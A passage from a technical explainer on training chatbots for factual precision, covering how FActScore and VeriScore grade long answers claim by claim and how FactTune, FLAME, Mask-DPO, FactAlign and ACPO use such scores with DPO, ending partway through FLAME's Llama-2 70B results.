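# Training chatbots for factual precision: FactTune, FLAME and related methods

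## What is factual precision, and how can a model be trained on it?

Factual precision is the share of the factual claims in a text that are correct. Researchers use it chiefly to measure long answers from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2023, some have also used it to train models. A model writes several answers to a question, an automatic fact-checker scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to produce the high-scoring answers. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced FactTune, an early method of this kind, and Lin and colleagues followed with FLAME in May 2024. Later methods apply the same idea through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and the checker scores them.

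All of these methods aim to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to state plausible falsehoods with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

A long answer usually contains both true and false statements, so it can't be graded as simply right or wrong the way a date can. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial systems of the time to write short biographies. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed true and false pieces. Errors were more common towards the end of a biography. They were also much more common for obscure people, with ChatGPT's precision falling from 80% to 16% as the subjects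 became less well known.

### What ordinary training rewards

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and trains the model to favour the better kind. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for an open model, which went through pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), two shorter stages of the same type, and then SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later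 stages, developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training.

None of the first three stages directly trains a model to be truthful. Tian and colleagues illustrate this for pre-training with the question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" (the cellist was born in Paris). The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the words that came next in the training text. A model that nearly always replies "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but its loss is very high whenever the text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones, gets a lower loss.

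Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the text reads "He was born in Paris". The first model assigns that sentence a probability of one in a million, so its loss is 13.8. The second model spreads its probability evenly over a hundred replies, including this one, so it assigns the sentence a probability of one in a hundred and its loss is 4.6. The second model is far better by the measure used in pre-training, even though half of its replies name the wrong city.

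Likelihood training need not favour falsehood. A model that perfectly matched error-free text would make no errors, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. Their analysis of realistic models predicts errors even when the training text contains none. Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are the clearest case. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a pre-trained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

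SFT applies the same loss to a smaller and better set of texts, so the same argument applies. Preference training replaces that loss with one based on a judge's preferences. Human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out, so a model can learn to sound sure. A judge may also mark down falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which preference training reduced some common misconceptions, but accuracy affects the training only as far as the judge notices it. Reinforcement learning with a checking program comes closer to rewarding truth, since a wrong sum gets no reward. But it suits mathematics and code, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) stress in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that no equally reliable check exists for long, open-ended answers.

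### Checking an answer claim by claim

FActScore, the measure that Min and colleagues built, is an approximate check of that sort. It begins by having a language model break the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. For each claim, a search program then retrieves passages from a reference text; in the original set-up these were five passages from the subject's Wikipedia page. A second language model reads the passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?", and its reply is the verdict. If the answer contains $T$ claims and the reference supports $S$ of them, its factual precision is

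$$P = \frac{S}{T}.$$

One sentence in their human-annotated data, a list of television shows in which Ylona Garcia had appeared, yielded eight claims. Annotators found support in Wikipedia for four, including her appearance in *ASAP*, but none for her appearances in two other shows. They marked the last two claims, that each of those other shows is a television show, as irrelevant because they only elaborate on the unsupported claims. Irrelevant claims still count in the denominator, so the sentence scores 4 out of 8.

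Human checking of this kind is slow and expensive. Tian and colleagues cite figures of about nine minutes per biography for a professional fact-checker and about $2,000 for 505 biographies. At those rates, checking a modest training set of 3,000 answers would take 450 hours and cost nearly $12,000, which is why automatic checking matters so much for training.

The automatic version, using the best variant for each system, came within two percentage points of the human score when Min and colleagues averaged over a system's biographies. Its verdicts on individual claims were less reliable. On a scale where 100 means that the checker flags every unsupported claim and no supported ones, the best checker reached 87.5 on biographies from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, but only 65.8 on those from the search-based system Perplexity. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average over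 many biographies, but they may not when training compares one answer with another.

The definition also assumes that "correct" means "supported by the chosen source", but when Min and colleagues looked up 30 unsupported claims about little-known people, they found support for three elsewhere on the web. Every claim has equal weight, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as an invented criminal conviction. Each claim is also checked separately, so false combinations of supported claims can go undetected. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) show a biography of "Dick Hanley" that combines a swimmer's birth date with the death date of an American football figure of the same name. The biography scores 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it, even though no such man existed. They deliberately chose names that several people share, so this failure is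 probably rarer in ordinary use.

VeriScore, a later measure by Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions, advice and figures of speech. It checks each claim against up to ten Google Search results instead of Wikipedia, and combines precision with a measure of how much the answer covers.

### Precision against detail

Two invented answers to the same question show the reason for that addition. The longer one makes 20 claims, 14 of them correct, for a precision of 0.70. The shorter one makes 10 claims, 8 of them correct, for a precision of 0.80, so it scores higher despite containing fewer correct claims. In the extreme case, as Chen and colleagues observe, an answer with one safe fact gets the same perfect score as an answer with fifty facts and no errors, though the second is far harder to produce. They therefore also report the detail level, $S$,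 which is the number of correct claims in the answer.

Which answer is better depends on the use. The longer one contains six more true claims and four more false ones, and many people would prefer the shorter one for a question about drug doses. Precision alone can't account for the use, because the shorter of these two answers always has the higher precision.

VeriScore settles the matter by fixing a number $K$ of correct claims that counts as full coverage. Recall is then $R_K = \min(1, S/K)$, and the final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR_K/(P+R_K)$. The result depends heavily on $K$:

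| Answer | Claims | Detail level | Precision | F1@K, K = 20 | F1@K, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Shorter | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

With $K$ at 20, the longer answer scores much higher than the shorter one, but with $K$ at 8 it again scores lower. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims extracted from the answers of all the models under comparison. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which still uses VeriScore as its main measure, sets $K$ to the median number of supported claims, which is never higher. VeriScores reported in different papers can therefore measure somewhat different things.

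### From a score to a training signal

The simplest way to train on such a score is to keep the best of several answers and use it for SFT. FactTune and FLAME instead build preference pairs from two answers to the same prompt, using the checker in place of a human judge to label the one with higher factual precision as better.

Both methods then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised as a shortcut. The older procedure first trained a separate reward model to predict which answer a judge would prefer. It then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the best possible model under that penalty has a known form: its probability for an answer is the starting model's probability multiplied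 by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. One can therefore solve for the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities. The rescaling factor depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, and no separate reward model is necessary. For one pair, the resulting loss is

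$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one. $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to the prompt under the model being trained, and $p_0(y)$ is its probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy from the end of SFT. The log-probability ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. The margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' ratios. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the model ranks the pair correctly. A larger $\beta$ gives a larger margin for the same change, so the loss falls with less movement away from the reference model. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

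With $\beta$ at 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the loss on one pair starts at $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693, because the two models are identical and both log-probability ratios are zero. If the ratio after some training is +2 for the better answer and −1 for the worse one, the better answer is about 7.4 times as likely as before and the worse one about 0.37 times as likely. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.574, and the loss is about 0.554. The pair's weight in the gradient also falls from 0.5 to about 0.43, so pairs that the model still ranks wrongly affect the update more.

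This loss has no term for truth, so the model learns about accuracy only from the choice of $y_w$ and $y_l$. If the two invented answers above were paired and ranked by precision, DPO would raise the probability of the one with fewer correct claims. The loss also doesn't depend on how far apart the two scores are. A pair scoring 0.80 and 0.70 counts as much as a pair scoring 0.90 and 0.10, even though the checker's errors could easily reverse the ranking of the first pair.

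### Offline and online training

In standard DPO, which is an offline method, the developer collects and scores all the answers before training starts, and the set then stays fixed. FactTune and FLAME both work this way. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that the model changes during training, so the stored pairs may become less representative of what it would now write.

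Online training scores new answers from the current model at every step. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If three answers score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, they receive +0.1, 0 and −0.1 respectively. The size of the gap between scores therefore affects training, unlike in DPO.

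Offline and online training are two ends of a scale. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested points along it by varying how often the model that writes the answers receives the latest weights. On a set of mathematics problems, their 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 47.4% before training and 53.7% after offline DPO. Online DPO, GRPO and DPO with updates every 10 or 100 steps all scored between 57% and 59%. The gap was wider in a test of general helpfulness. A judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those of a fixed comparison model 53% of the time after offline DPO, and 83% after online DPO. Updating the weights regularly seems to bring most of the gain, even if not at every step.

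Those experiments used a mathematics checker and a model of human preferences as rewards, both of which return a score quickly. A factual checker is slower because it has to extract claims, search for evidence and judge each claim. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues ran these operations in parallel and brought the time below five seconds, which made online training on long factual answers practical. It is less certain whether online training also makes the answers more accurate than offline training does. When Amatya and colleagues trained one base model with two offline and three online methods, the choice between offline and online made little difference.

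## How does FactTune work, and how far do its gains reach?

FactTune applies DPO to pairs of answers that an automatic scorer has ranked by factual accuracy. Tian and colleagues tested it on requests for short biographies and on questions about common medical conditions. They trained the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2, open models that Meta released in 2023, so the results come from much weaker models than today's.

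### From sampled answers to preference pairs

The biography set covered 355 well-known people, 296 for training and 59 for testing. Llama-1 wrote ten short biographies of each person, with enough randomness that they differed. In the SFT stage, the model learned to imitate all of these biographies, good and bad. A scorer then rated each one, and any two biographies of the same person with different scores became a preference pair for DPO. Ten biographies form 45 pairs, so 296 people give at most 13,320 pairs, minus any ties. The medical set covered 200 conditions, 150 of them for training, with six questions per condition and six answers per question. That gives at most 13,500 pairs.

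Each of the ten biographies can appear in nine pairs. If there are no ties, the best is preferred in all nine and the worst in none. The fifth-best is preferred in five and rejected in four, so the effects on its probability largely cancel. The model therefore learns mostly from the biographies near the top and bottom of each ranking.

### Two ways to score an answer

FactTune-FS uses FActScore. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 extracts the claims, and a version of Llama-1 specialised for fact-checking judges them. Tian and colleagues chose only people and conditions with Wikipedia pages, because the score is meaningless without a good reference text. After training, the model answers without any search.

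FactTune-MC (for "model confidence") needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 again extracts the claims, but then turns each one into a question. Llama-1 answers that question 20 times, a simple program groups the replies that use the same words, and the share of replies in the largest group is the claim's score. The full answer's score is the average over its claims. The prompt asks GPT-3.5 for specific questions, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The vaguer "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could bring the reply "basketball" as well as "cello", which would lower the score for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge.

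Suppose an answer claims that the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1953. The question is then "In what year was Yo-Yo Ma born?" If 14 of the 20 replies give 1955 and six give 1953, the claim scores 14/20, or 0.7. Ma was born in 1955, so the claim is false. An answer with the correct year would also have scored 0.7, because the score depends only on the question behind the claim.

That is partly deliberate. In the version of their paper published at the ICLR 2024 machine learning conference, Tian and colleagues explain that they want the model to choose details it is likely to get right. The method relies on calibration, meaning that a model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. A calibrated model can learn to leave out a birth year it doesn't know. But calibration holds only on average. If 19 of the 20 replies had given 1951, the false claim would have scored 0.95, and training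 would have favoured answers that mention the birth year. A check against Wikipedia would catch this error.

The 2024 version adds a variant, expected confidence, which sums the squares of the groups' shares. In the first example this is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. It has the same weakness of ignoring the year in the answer.

### Results on biographies and medical questions

The ICLR version changed most of the figures. It used 463 people, 288 of them for training, which lowers the maximum number of biography pairs to 12,960. The test set grew from 59 people to 125. The table shows the Llama-2 biography results from both versions, including the average number of claims per answer as counted by FActScore. "Chat" is Llama-2-Chat, an assistant that Meta had tuned on human preferences.

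| Model | Correct / incorrect, 2023 | Precision, 2023 | Correct / incorrect, 2024 | Precision, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.19 / 5.19 | 0.701 | 13.47 / 6.49 | 0.687 |
| Chat | 19.03 / 6.41 | 0.748 | 21.41 / 6.30 | 0.774 |
| FactTune-FS | 17.06 / 2.00 | 0.895 | 19.32 / 2.76 | 0.880 |
| FactTune-MC | 11.31 / 2.06 | 0.846 | 11.74 / 3.51 | 0.783 |

In the main result of the 2023 version, FactTune-FS had a 58% lower error rate than Llama-2-Chat on biographies and a 40% lower rate on medical questions. The error rate is one minus precision. On biographies, precision was 0.748 for Llama-2-Chat and 0.895 for FactTune-FS, giving error rates of 0.252 and 0.105. On medical questions, precision was 0.636 for Llama-2-Chat and 0.783 for FactTune-FS, giving error rates of 0.364 and 0.217.

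The abstract of the 2024 version says error rates fell by 53% for biographies and 50% for medical questions. The medical figure matches the new results, but the biography figure does not. The biography error rate fell from 0.226 to 0.120, a reduction of 47%. The new rate is 53% of the old one, so the abstract may give the remaining share by mistake instead of the reduction.

Chat is also an awkward comparison because it is a general assistant, while FactTune-FS was trained on the type of question in the test. Compared with the SFT model, a fairer baseline, FactTune-FS made 40% more correct claims and 61% fewer incorrect ones in the 2023 results, so it did not gain precision merely by writing less. FactTune-MC did lose some detail. On biographies in the 2024 results, it made little more than half as many correct claims as Chat, and its precision was barely higher.

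The gain was smaller when Tian and colleagues applied FactTune-FS to Chat itself. In the 2023 version, precision on biographies rose from 0.748 to 0.831, cutting the error rate by about a third, and precision on medical questions rose from 0.636 to 0.682. In the 2024 version, precision on biographies rose from 0.774 to 0.821. DoLa, a method that needs no further training and changes only how a model picks the next word, came close to FactTune-FS in the 2023 results on biographies, raising Chat's precision to 0.802, but it lowered precision on medical questions from 0.636 to 0.582.

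### What people noticed in the answers

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the training pairs and to measure the results, so they also hired people online to count the errors in answers from Llama-1. On biographies, the human precision score rose from 0.582 for the SFT model to 0.846 for FactTune-FS. The FActScore results for the same answers were too high, at 0.669 and 0.921, but the gain was almost the same size. On medical questions, the human score rose from 0.662 to 0.838. This is good evidence that the model made fewer errors, though it comes from only 25 answers per model, and the human checkers also relied on Wikipedia.

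FactTune also changed the style of the answers. GPT-4 judged FactTune-FS less conversational than the SFT model on 77.5% of 40 questions with Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 questions with Llama-2. In a separate comparison in the paper's 2024 version, GPT-4 judged FactTune-FS more fluent than the SFT model on only 33% of samples, compared with 75% for FactTune-MC. The paper prints a FactTune-FS biography of the film-maker Greta Gerwig that lists *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America* twice, first as her best-known films and then as examples of her work. The biography also wrongly says she was nominated for the Best Actress Oscar for *Lady Bird*, which she directed but did not act in.

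### Training on biographies, testing on other tasks

A developer can't train on every type of question, so the value of FactTune depends on how well its gains carry over to questions the model wasn't trained on. Tian and colleagues included one test of this in the 2024 version. Training Chat on the medical pairs raised its precision on biographies from 0.774 to 0.796, about half the gain from training on biographies. Training it on biographies raised its medical precision from 0.619 to 0.635, about a third of the gain from medical training.

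Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, ran a broader test. They built about 2,700 preference pairs from biographies of famous people for each of two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and ranked the answers with FActScore. They then trained the models with DPO and four related algorithms. Besides biographies, the tests included open-ended questions on other subjects, short factual questions, and questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize). The results for DPO, in per cent, were:

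| Test | Llama-2, before → after | Llama-3, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies (precision) | 82.1 → 87.4 | 86.4 → 91.9 |
| Open-ended questions (precision) | 60.4 → 62.4 | 69.1 → 72.3 |
| False premises (accuracy) | 23.0 → 36.2 | 82.9 → 56.0 |
| Short questions (accuracy) | 68.1 → 65.1 | 74.3 → 70.2 |

Precision on open-ended questions rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and algorithm, but never by more than four points. Accuracy on short questions fell in all ten. On false premises, Llama-2 improved with every algorithm, while Llama-3 got worse with four of the five, by as much as 36 points. Yuan and colleagues report a maximum drop of 8.47%, but that figure is for the average of all four tests, so it greatly understates the drop on false premises.

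To explain the weak results, Yuan and colleagues compared each word of a trained model's answer with what the original model would have predicted from the same preceding text. The trained model's choices departed from the original model's ranking about three times as often on biographies as on open-ended questions. They conclude that the main problem is "under-alignment", meaning that training had hardly changed the model outside biographies. This fits the small gains on open-ended questions but doesn't explain Llama-3's losses on false premises, because they tested only Llama-2 and left out those questions.

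More data of the same type did not help. As Yuan and colleagues added biography pairs, precision on long answers soon levelled off and accuracy on short questions fell sharply. Using pairs with a clearer difference in precision did not help either, since pairs with a gap between 0.1 and 0.2 gave better results on the other tasks than pairs with a larger gap.

### Giving credit to single claims and sentences

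One possible cause is that a preference pair carries very little information about individual facts. If the better biography has nine true sentences and one false one, DPO raises the probability of all ten. It also lowers the probability of the true sentences in the worse biography. Three methods are designed to make this training signal more precise.

Yuan and colleagues added preference pairs about single claims, which they call atomic preferences. They extracted claims from the biographies and asked the model several times whether each one was true. When the model gave both right and wrong verdicts on a claim, they made a preference pair from one of each. They added 2,063 such pairs for each model. With DPO, Llama-3's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 67.3% on false premises and from 70.2% to 77.3% on short questions. But its precision on open-ended questions fell from 72.3% to 69.5%, and its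 average over the four tests stayed below that of the untrained model. The extra pairs consist of true-or-false verdicts, so it isn't surprising that they helped more with short answers than with long ones. On Llama-2, though, they also improved long answers.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, keep the pairs of long answers but leave some sentences out of the loss. The log-probability ratio $\rho(y)$ of an answer is the sum of the ratios $\rho(s_i)$ of its sentences, each given the text before it. Mask-DPO therefore replaces the two sums in the DPO loss with

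$$\rho_{\text{mask}}(y_w) = \sum_{s_i\ \text{correct}} \rho(s_i), \qquad \rho_{\text{mask}}(y_l) = \sum_{s_j\ \text{incorrect}} \rho(s_j).$$

In the example above, training no longer rewards the false sentence in the better biography or penalizes the true sentences in the worse one. A separate model, ANAH-v2, classifies the sentences as correct or incorrect.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 questions about topics not in the training set. With ANAH-v2 as the grader, the share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for DPO without the mask. But ANAH-v2 had also chosen the training pairs. With FActScore as the grader, precision on the same test rose only from 19.4% to 25.6%, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the grader.

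They also tested the model on biographies, which it had not trained on. Precision rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, while correct claims per answer fell from an average of 16.8 to 12.2. Their own run of FactTune on the same base model reached 38.0% precision with 15.9 correct claims, so the mask added little precision on this test and reduced detail. The FactTune result is fairly favourable, and is one of the few on a model newer than Llama-2.

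The choice of training data made a large difference. The model scored 69.0% on unseen topics when trained on 2,682 questions, each on a different topic, but 65.0% when the same number of questions covered only 894 topics. Training on answers from another model, InternLM2, instead of Llama's own lowered the final score from 77.5% to 59.4%. That may help explain why FactTune did less for Llama-2-Chat, since the answers it used to train that model came from Llama-1.

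*FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) assigns credit to sentences differently. It uses Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each answer, whereas DPO needs a pair of answers. An answer is good if its F1@100, which combines precision with coverage, is above 0.75. A second loss treats each sentence as a continuation of the text before it, and a sentence is good only if the reference supports every claim in it. KTO makes this practical because DPO would need two alternative sentences after the same text. Huang and Chen also sampled new answers from the model over three rounds of training.

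In a single round of training on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, removing the sentence loss lowered precision from 78.4% to 73.3%, so assigning credit to individual sentences helped. The full method raised F1@100 from 61.7 to 86.5, but most of that gain came from longer answers. The average number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. These averages imply that unsupported claims also increased, from roughly 15 to 28 per answer. On Llama-3-8B, precision rose more, from 71.9% to 78.5%, and the number of claims grew by less than a tenth.

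To see whether FactAlign works on new topics, Huang and Chen used it to train Gemma on 19 topics and tested the model on 19 others. Its F1@100 on the unseen topics rose from 61.4 to 72.2, compared with 76.5 on the topics it had trained on. However, FactAlign mixes factual data with general preference data, and the general data alone raised the score on unseen topics to 68.2, so the factual data added only 4 of the roughly 11 points. Even those 4 points may not reflect greater precision, because F1@100 also rewards coverage. The general data is hard to leave out, because without it the model often repeated itself. FLAME's developers also found that training for factuality alone makes a model less helpful.

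These results look more favourable than those of Yuan and colleagues, but the tests differ. FactAlign and Mask-DPO both trained on many topics. FactAlign tested mainly on new questions about those same topics. Its separate test on unseen topics and Mask-DPO's main test both kept the type of question the same. Yuan and colleagues trained only on biographies, then tested on different subjects and different types of question. All three found some improvement on long factual answers about new subjects, where their tests are most alike. Yuan and colleagues found the clearest losses on short answers and false premises, which FactAlign and Mask-DPO did not test.

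### A later method without a reference text

*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea behind FactTune-MC, that a model's own consistency can stand in for a fact-checker. Its method, ACPO, samples 30 answers to each prompt and treats every sentence as a claim. A small program groups sentences with similar meanings across the 30 answers. An answer gains one point for each sentence in a group of two or more and loses one point for each sentence that stands alone. The answers with the highest and lowest totals form the pair for DPO.

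ACPO thus scores the statement in the answer instead of a question about it. It subtracts a point for an invented detail that appears only once, but still adds one for an error that the model makes repeatedly. The grouping may also be too coarse for some facts, because the program can rate two sentences that differ only in a date as very similar. But ACPO scores the answers to one prompt in 3.3 seconds, compared with nearly 23 minutes for a procedure that extracts and checks claims with GPT-4.

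On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, precision on biographies rose from 41.7% to 51.8%, and the number of claims fell from 88 to 67. On Llama-3-8B, precision rose only from 55.9% to 58.0%, but claims increased from 61 to 68. ACPO had higher precision than FactAlign in three of four comparisons on these two models. Shorter answers do not explain the gain on Phi-3. When the same team trained it to prefer the shortest answer, it made only about 11 claims per biography, and its precision was 42.8%, almost the same as before training.

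## Why does ordinary chatbot training add false claims, and does FLAME prevent it?

FactTune trains a model for one kind of question at a time. A general chatbot must also write stories, give advice and follow unusual instructions, and training it for these tasks can make its factual answers less accurate. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) investigates why and changes both SFT and DPO to limit this effect.

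### Better training answers, worse biographies

They began with a pilot on Llama-2 7B in which the only task was to write biographies, using 500 people for training and 183 for testing. With a few example biographies in its prompt, the pre-trained model reached a precision of 39.1% on FActScore. When a search program also supplied relevant passages, precision rose to 55.4%. The retrieval-based biographies therefore looked like better training material than the model's own, but training on them gave worse results:

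| Training | Answers to imitate or prefer | Answers to reject | Precision | Correct / incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| SFT | Model's own | – | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT | Retrieval-based | – | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO | Own, high FActScore | Own, low FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO | Retrieval-based | Own | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

The gap between the two SFT models is small and could partly be chance, but the 18-point gap between the two DPO models is too large to be explained that way. After DPO on retrieval-based answers, the model made about 48 claims per biography, up from 37 after SFT on the same kind of answer, but slightly fewer correct ones. Every preferred answer came from retrieval and every rejected one from the model alone, so the model may have learned only a surface difference between the two sources, such as a greater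 density of names and dates. FactTune avoids this problem because the model generates both answers in each pair and FActScore ranks them.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Lin and colleagues think that the retrieval-based answers did harm because they contained facts the model had not learned in pre-training. Suppose a retrieved passage gives an obscure politician's birthplace as Leeds. The training answer includes "Leeds", but the training prompt does not include the passage. The model can lower its loss by memorising this fact, or by becoming more likely to name a plausible birthplace for anyone it has learned little about. Human-written answers carry the same risk, since they can include facts that the writer knew or looked up but the model has not learned.

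Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on short factual questions. They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a Google model, many times and classed the fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then trained the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it did so. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

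$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u.$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact thus lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it. When the training set held only unknown facts, accuracy fell even on the test facts the model knew best, from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after the model had learned the whole set. Stopping early avoids most of the harm, because by then the model has learned few of the unknown facts.

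Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that when a model can't connect a training question to anything it knows, it can reduce its loss by learning a "blind guess", the mix of answers that works best on average across all such questions. It then uses the same guess for new unfamiliar questions. For a biography, the blind guess would be a fluent set of invented details. To test the mechanism, they trained Llama-2 7B on multiple-choice questions and made the target B or C for every unfamiliar one. On new questions, the model's predictions moved towards B and C as the questions became less familiar. In a similar test on trivia, labelling the unfamiliar questions "I don't know" taught the model to say so when it lacked the answer, while placing the same number of labels at random did not.

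The mechanism also applies to reward models. Kang and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B to write biographies by reinforcement learning, with a reward model that predicted a score based on FActScore. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers gave overly high scores to claims about unfamiliar people, and 53% of the final model's claims were true. With a reward model trained on Llama-2's own answers, 64% were true, compared with 47% after SFT alone.

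*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) confirms the harm but questions the mechanism. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 points from its peak when training included equal numbers of known and unknown facts, but stayed level without the unknown ones. They then taught a model the countries of 10,000 invented places. Its accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points when the invented names were built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", but by only 2.1 points when the names were made of random characters. If the harm came from a general habit of guessing, the two drops should have been similar. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar names.

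However, they count an answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the same question correctly before training. That definition excludes the process Kang and colleagues describe, in which a model invents details about people it never learned about. Both processes could lower the precision of a biography, and the FLAME pilot can't separate their effects.

If interference is the main problem, developers don't need to avoid unfamiliar facts. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy, and the drop in accuracy shrank from 15 points to 2 while the model still learned the new facts. On Alpaca, a set of general chatbot instructions, the drop was 7.4 points with ordinary SFT and 1.7 with the penalty. But these tests used short answers, so it isn't clear how much the penalty would help with biographies.

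### Rewards for longer answers

Preference training is a second cause of false claims. Judges of helpfulness tend to favour long and detailed answers, so the model learns to supply more detail whether or not it has the knowledge. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2 70B ordinary SFT followed by ordinary DPO, the DPO stage made its biographies 22% longer. The average number of correct claims per biography rose from 21.1 to 24.6, and the number of incorrect claims rose from 26.8 to 35.0. About 30% of the added claims were correct, so precision fell from 44.7% to 42.3%. Llama-2-Chat 70B did worse, with 23.4 correct claims and 43.6 incorrect ones.

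Answers can become both longer and more precise. Lin and colleagues also tested the models on factual questions from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied instructions. Ordinary DPO lengthened these answers by 64%, and precision rose from 38.6% to 41.6%. However, incorrect claims also rose, from 29.0 to 34.6 per answer.

### How FLAME changes the training

Lin and colleagues' ordinary training began with SFT on 3,200 instructions and human answers from the public Open Assistant collection. The resulting model then wrote several answers to each of about 20,000 further instructions and judged their helpfulness to produce preference pairs for DPO. FLAME keeps this framework but treats factual prompts differently.

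First, the ordinary SFT model classifies each prompt as fact-based or not. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" is fact-based, while a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon is not. The classification is rough, since the model also labels a request to solve a cubic equation as fact-based.

SFT still uses the human answers for prompts that are not fact-based, but for each fact-based prompt it uses ten answers generated by the pre-trained model. That model doesn't yet reliably follow instructions, so its prompt includes the five most similar instructions in the collection, with their human answers. The model copies the form of those answers but has to draw the facts from its own pre-training.

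In the DPO stage, the new SFT model writes four answers to each instruction and scores their helpfulness from 1 to 5. As in ordinary training, these scores determine one preference pair. For fact-based prompts, FLAME also pairs the answers with the highest and lowest factual precision, as measured by a checker with access to retrieved text. It discards this second pair if the two answers' helpfulness scores differ by more than 0.5, because such pairs might teach the model to prefer accurate but unhelpful answers.

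### Results on Llama-2 70B

The table shows the biography results and each model's win rate on AlpacaEval against the model trained with ordinary SFT and DPO. The judge was a version of GPT-4.

| Model | Precision | Correct / incorrect claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, with examples in the prompt | 53.1% | 15.3 / 13.5 | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Ordinary SFT, ordinary DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 50.0% |
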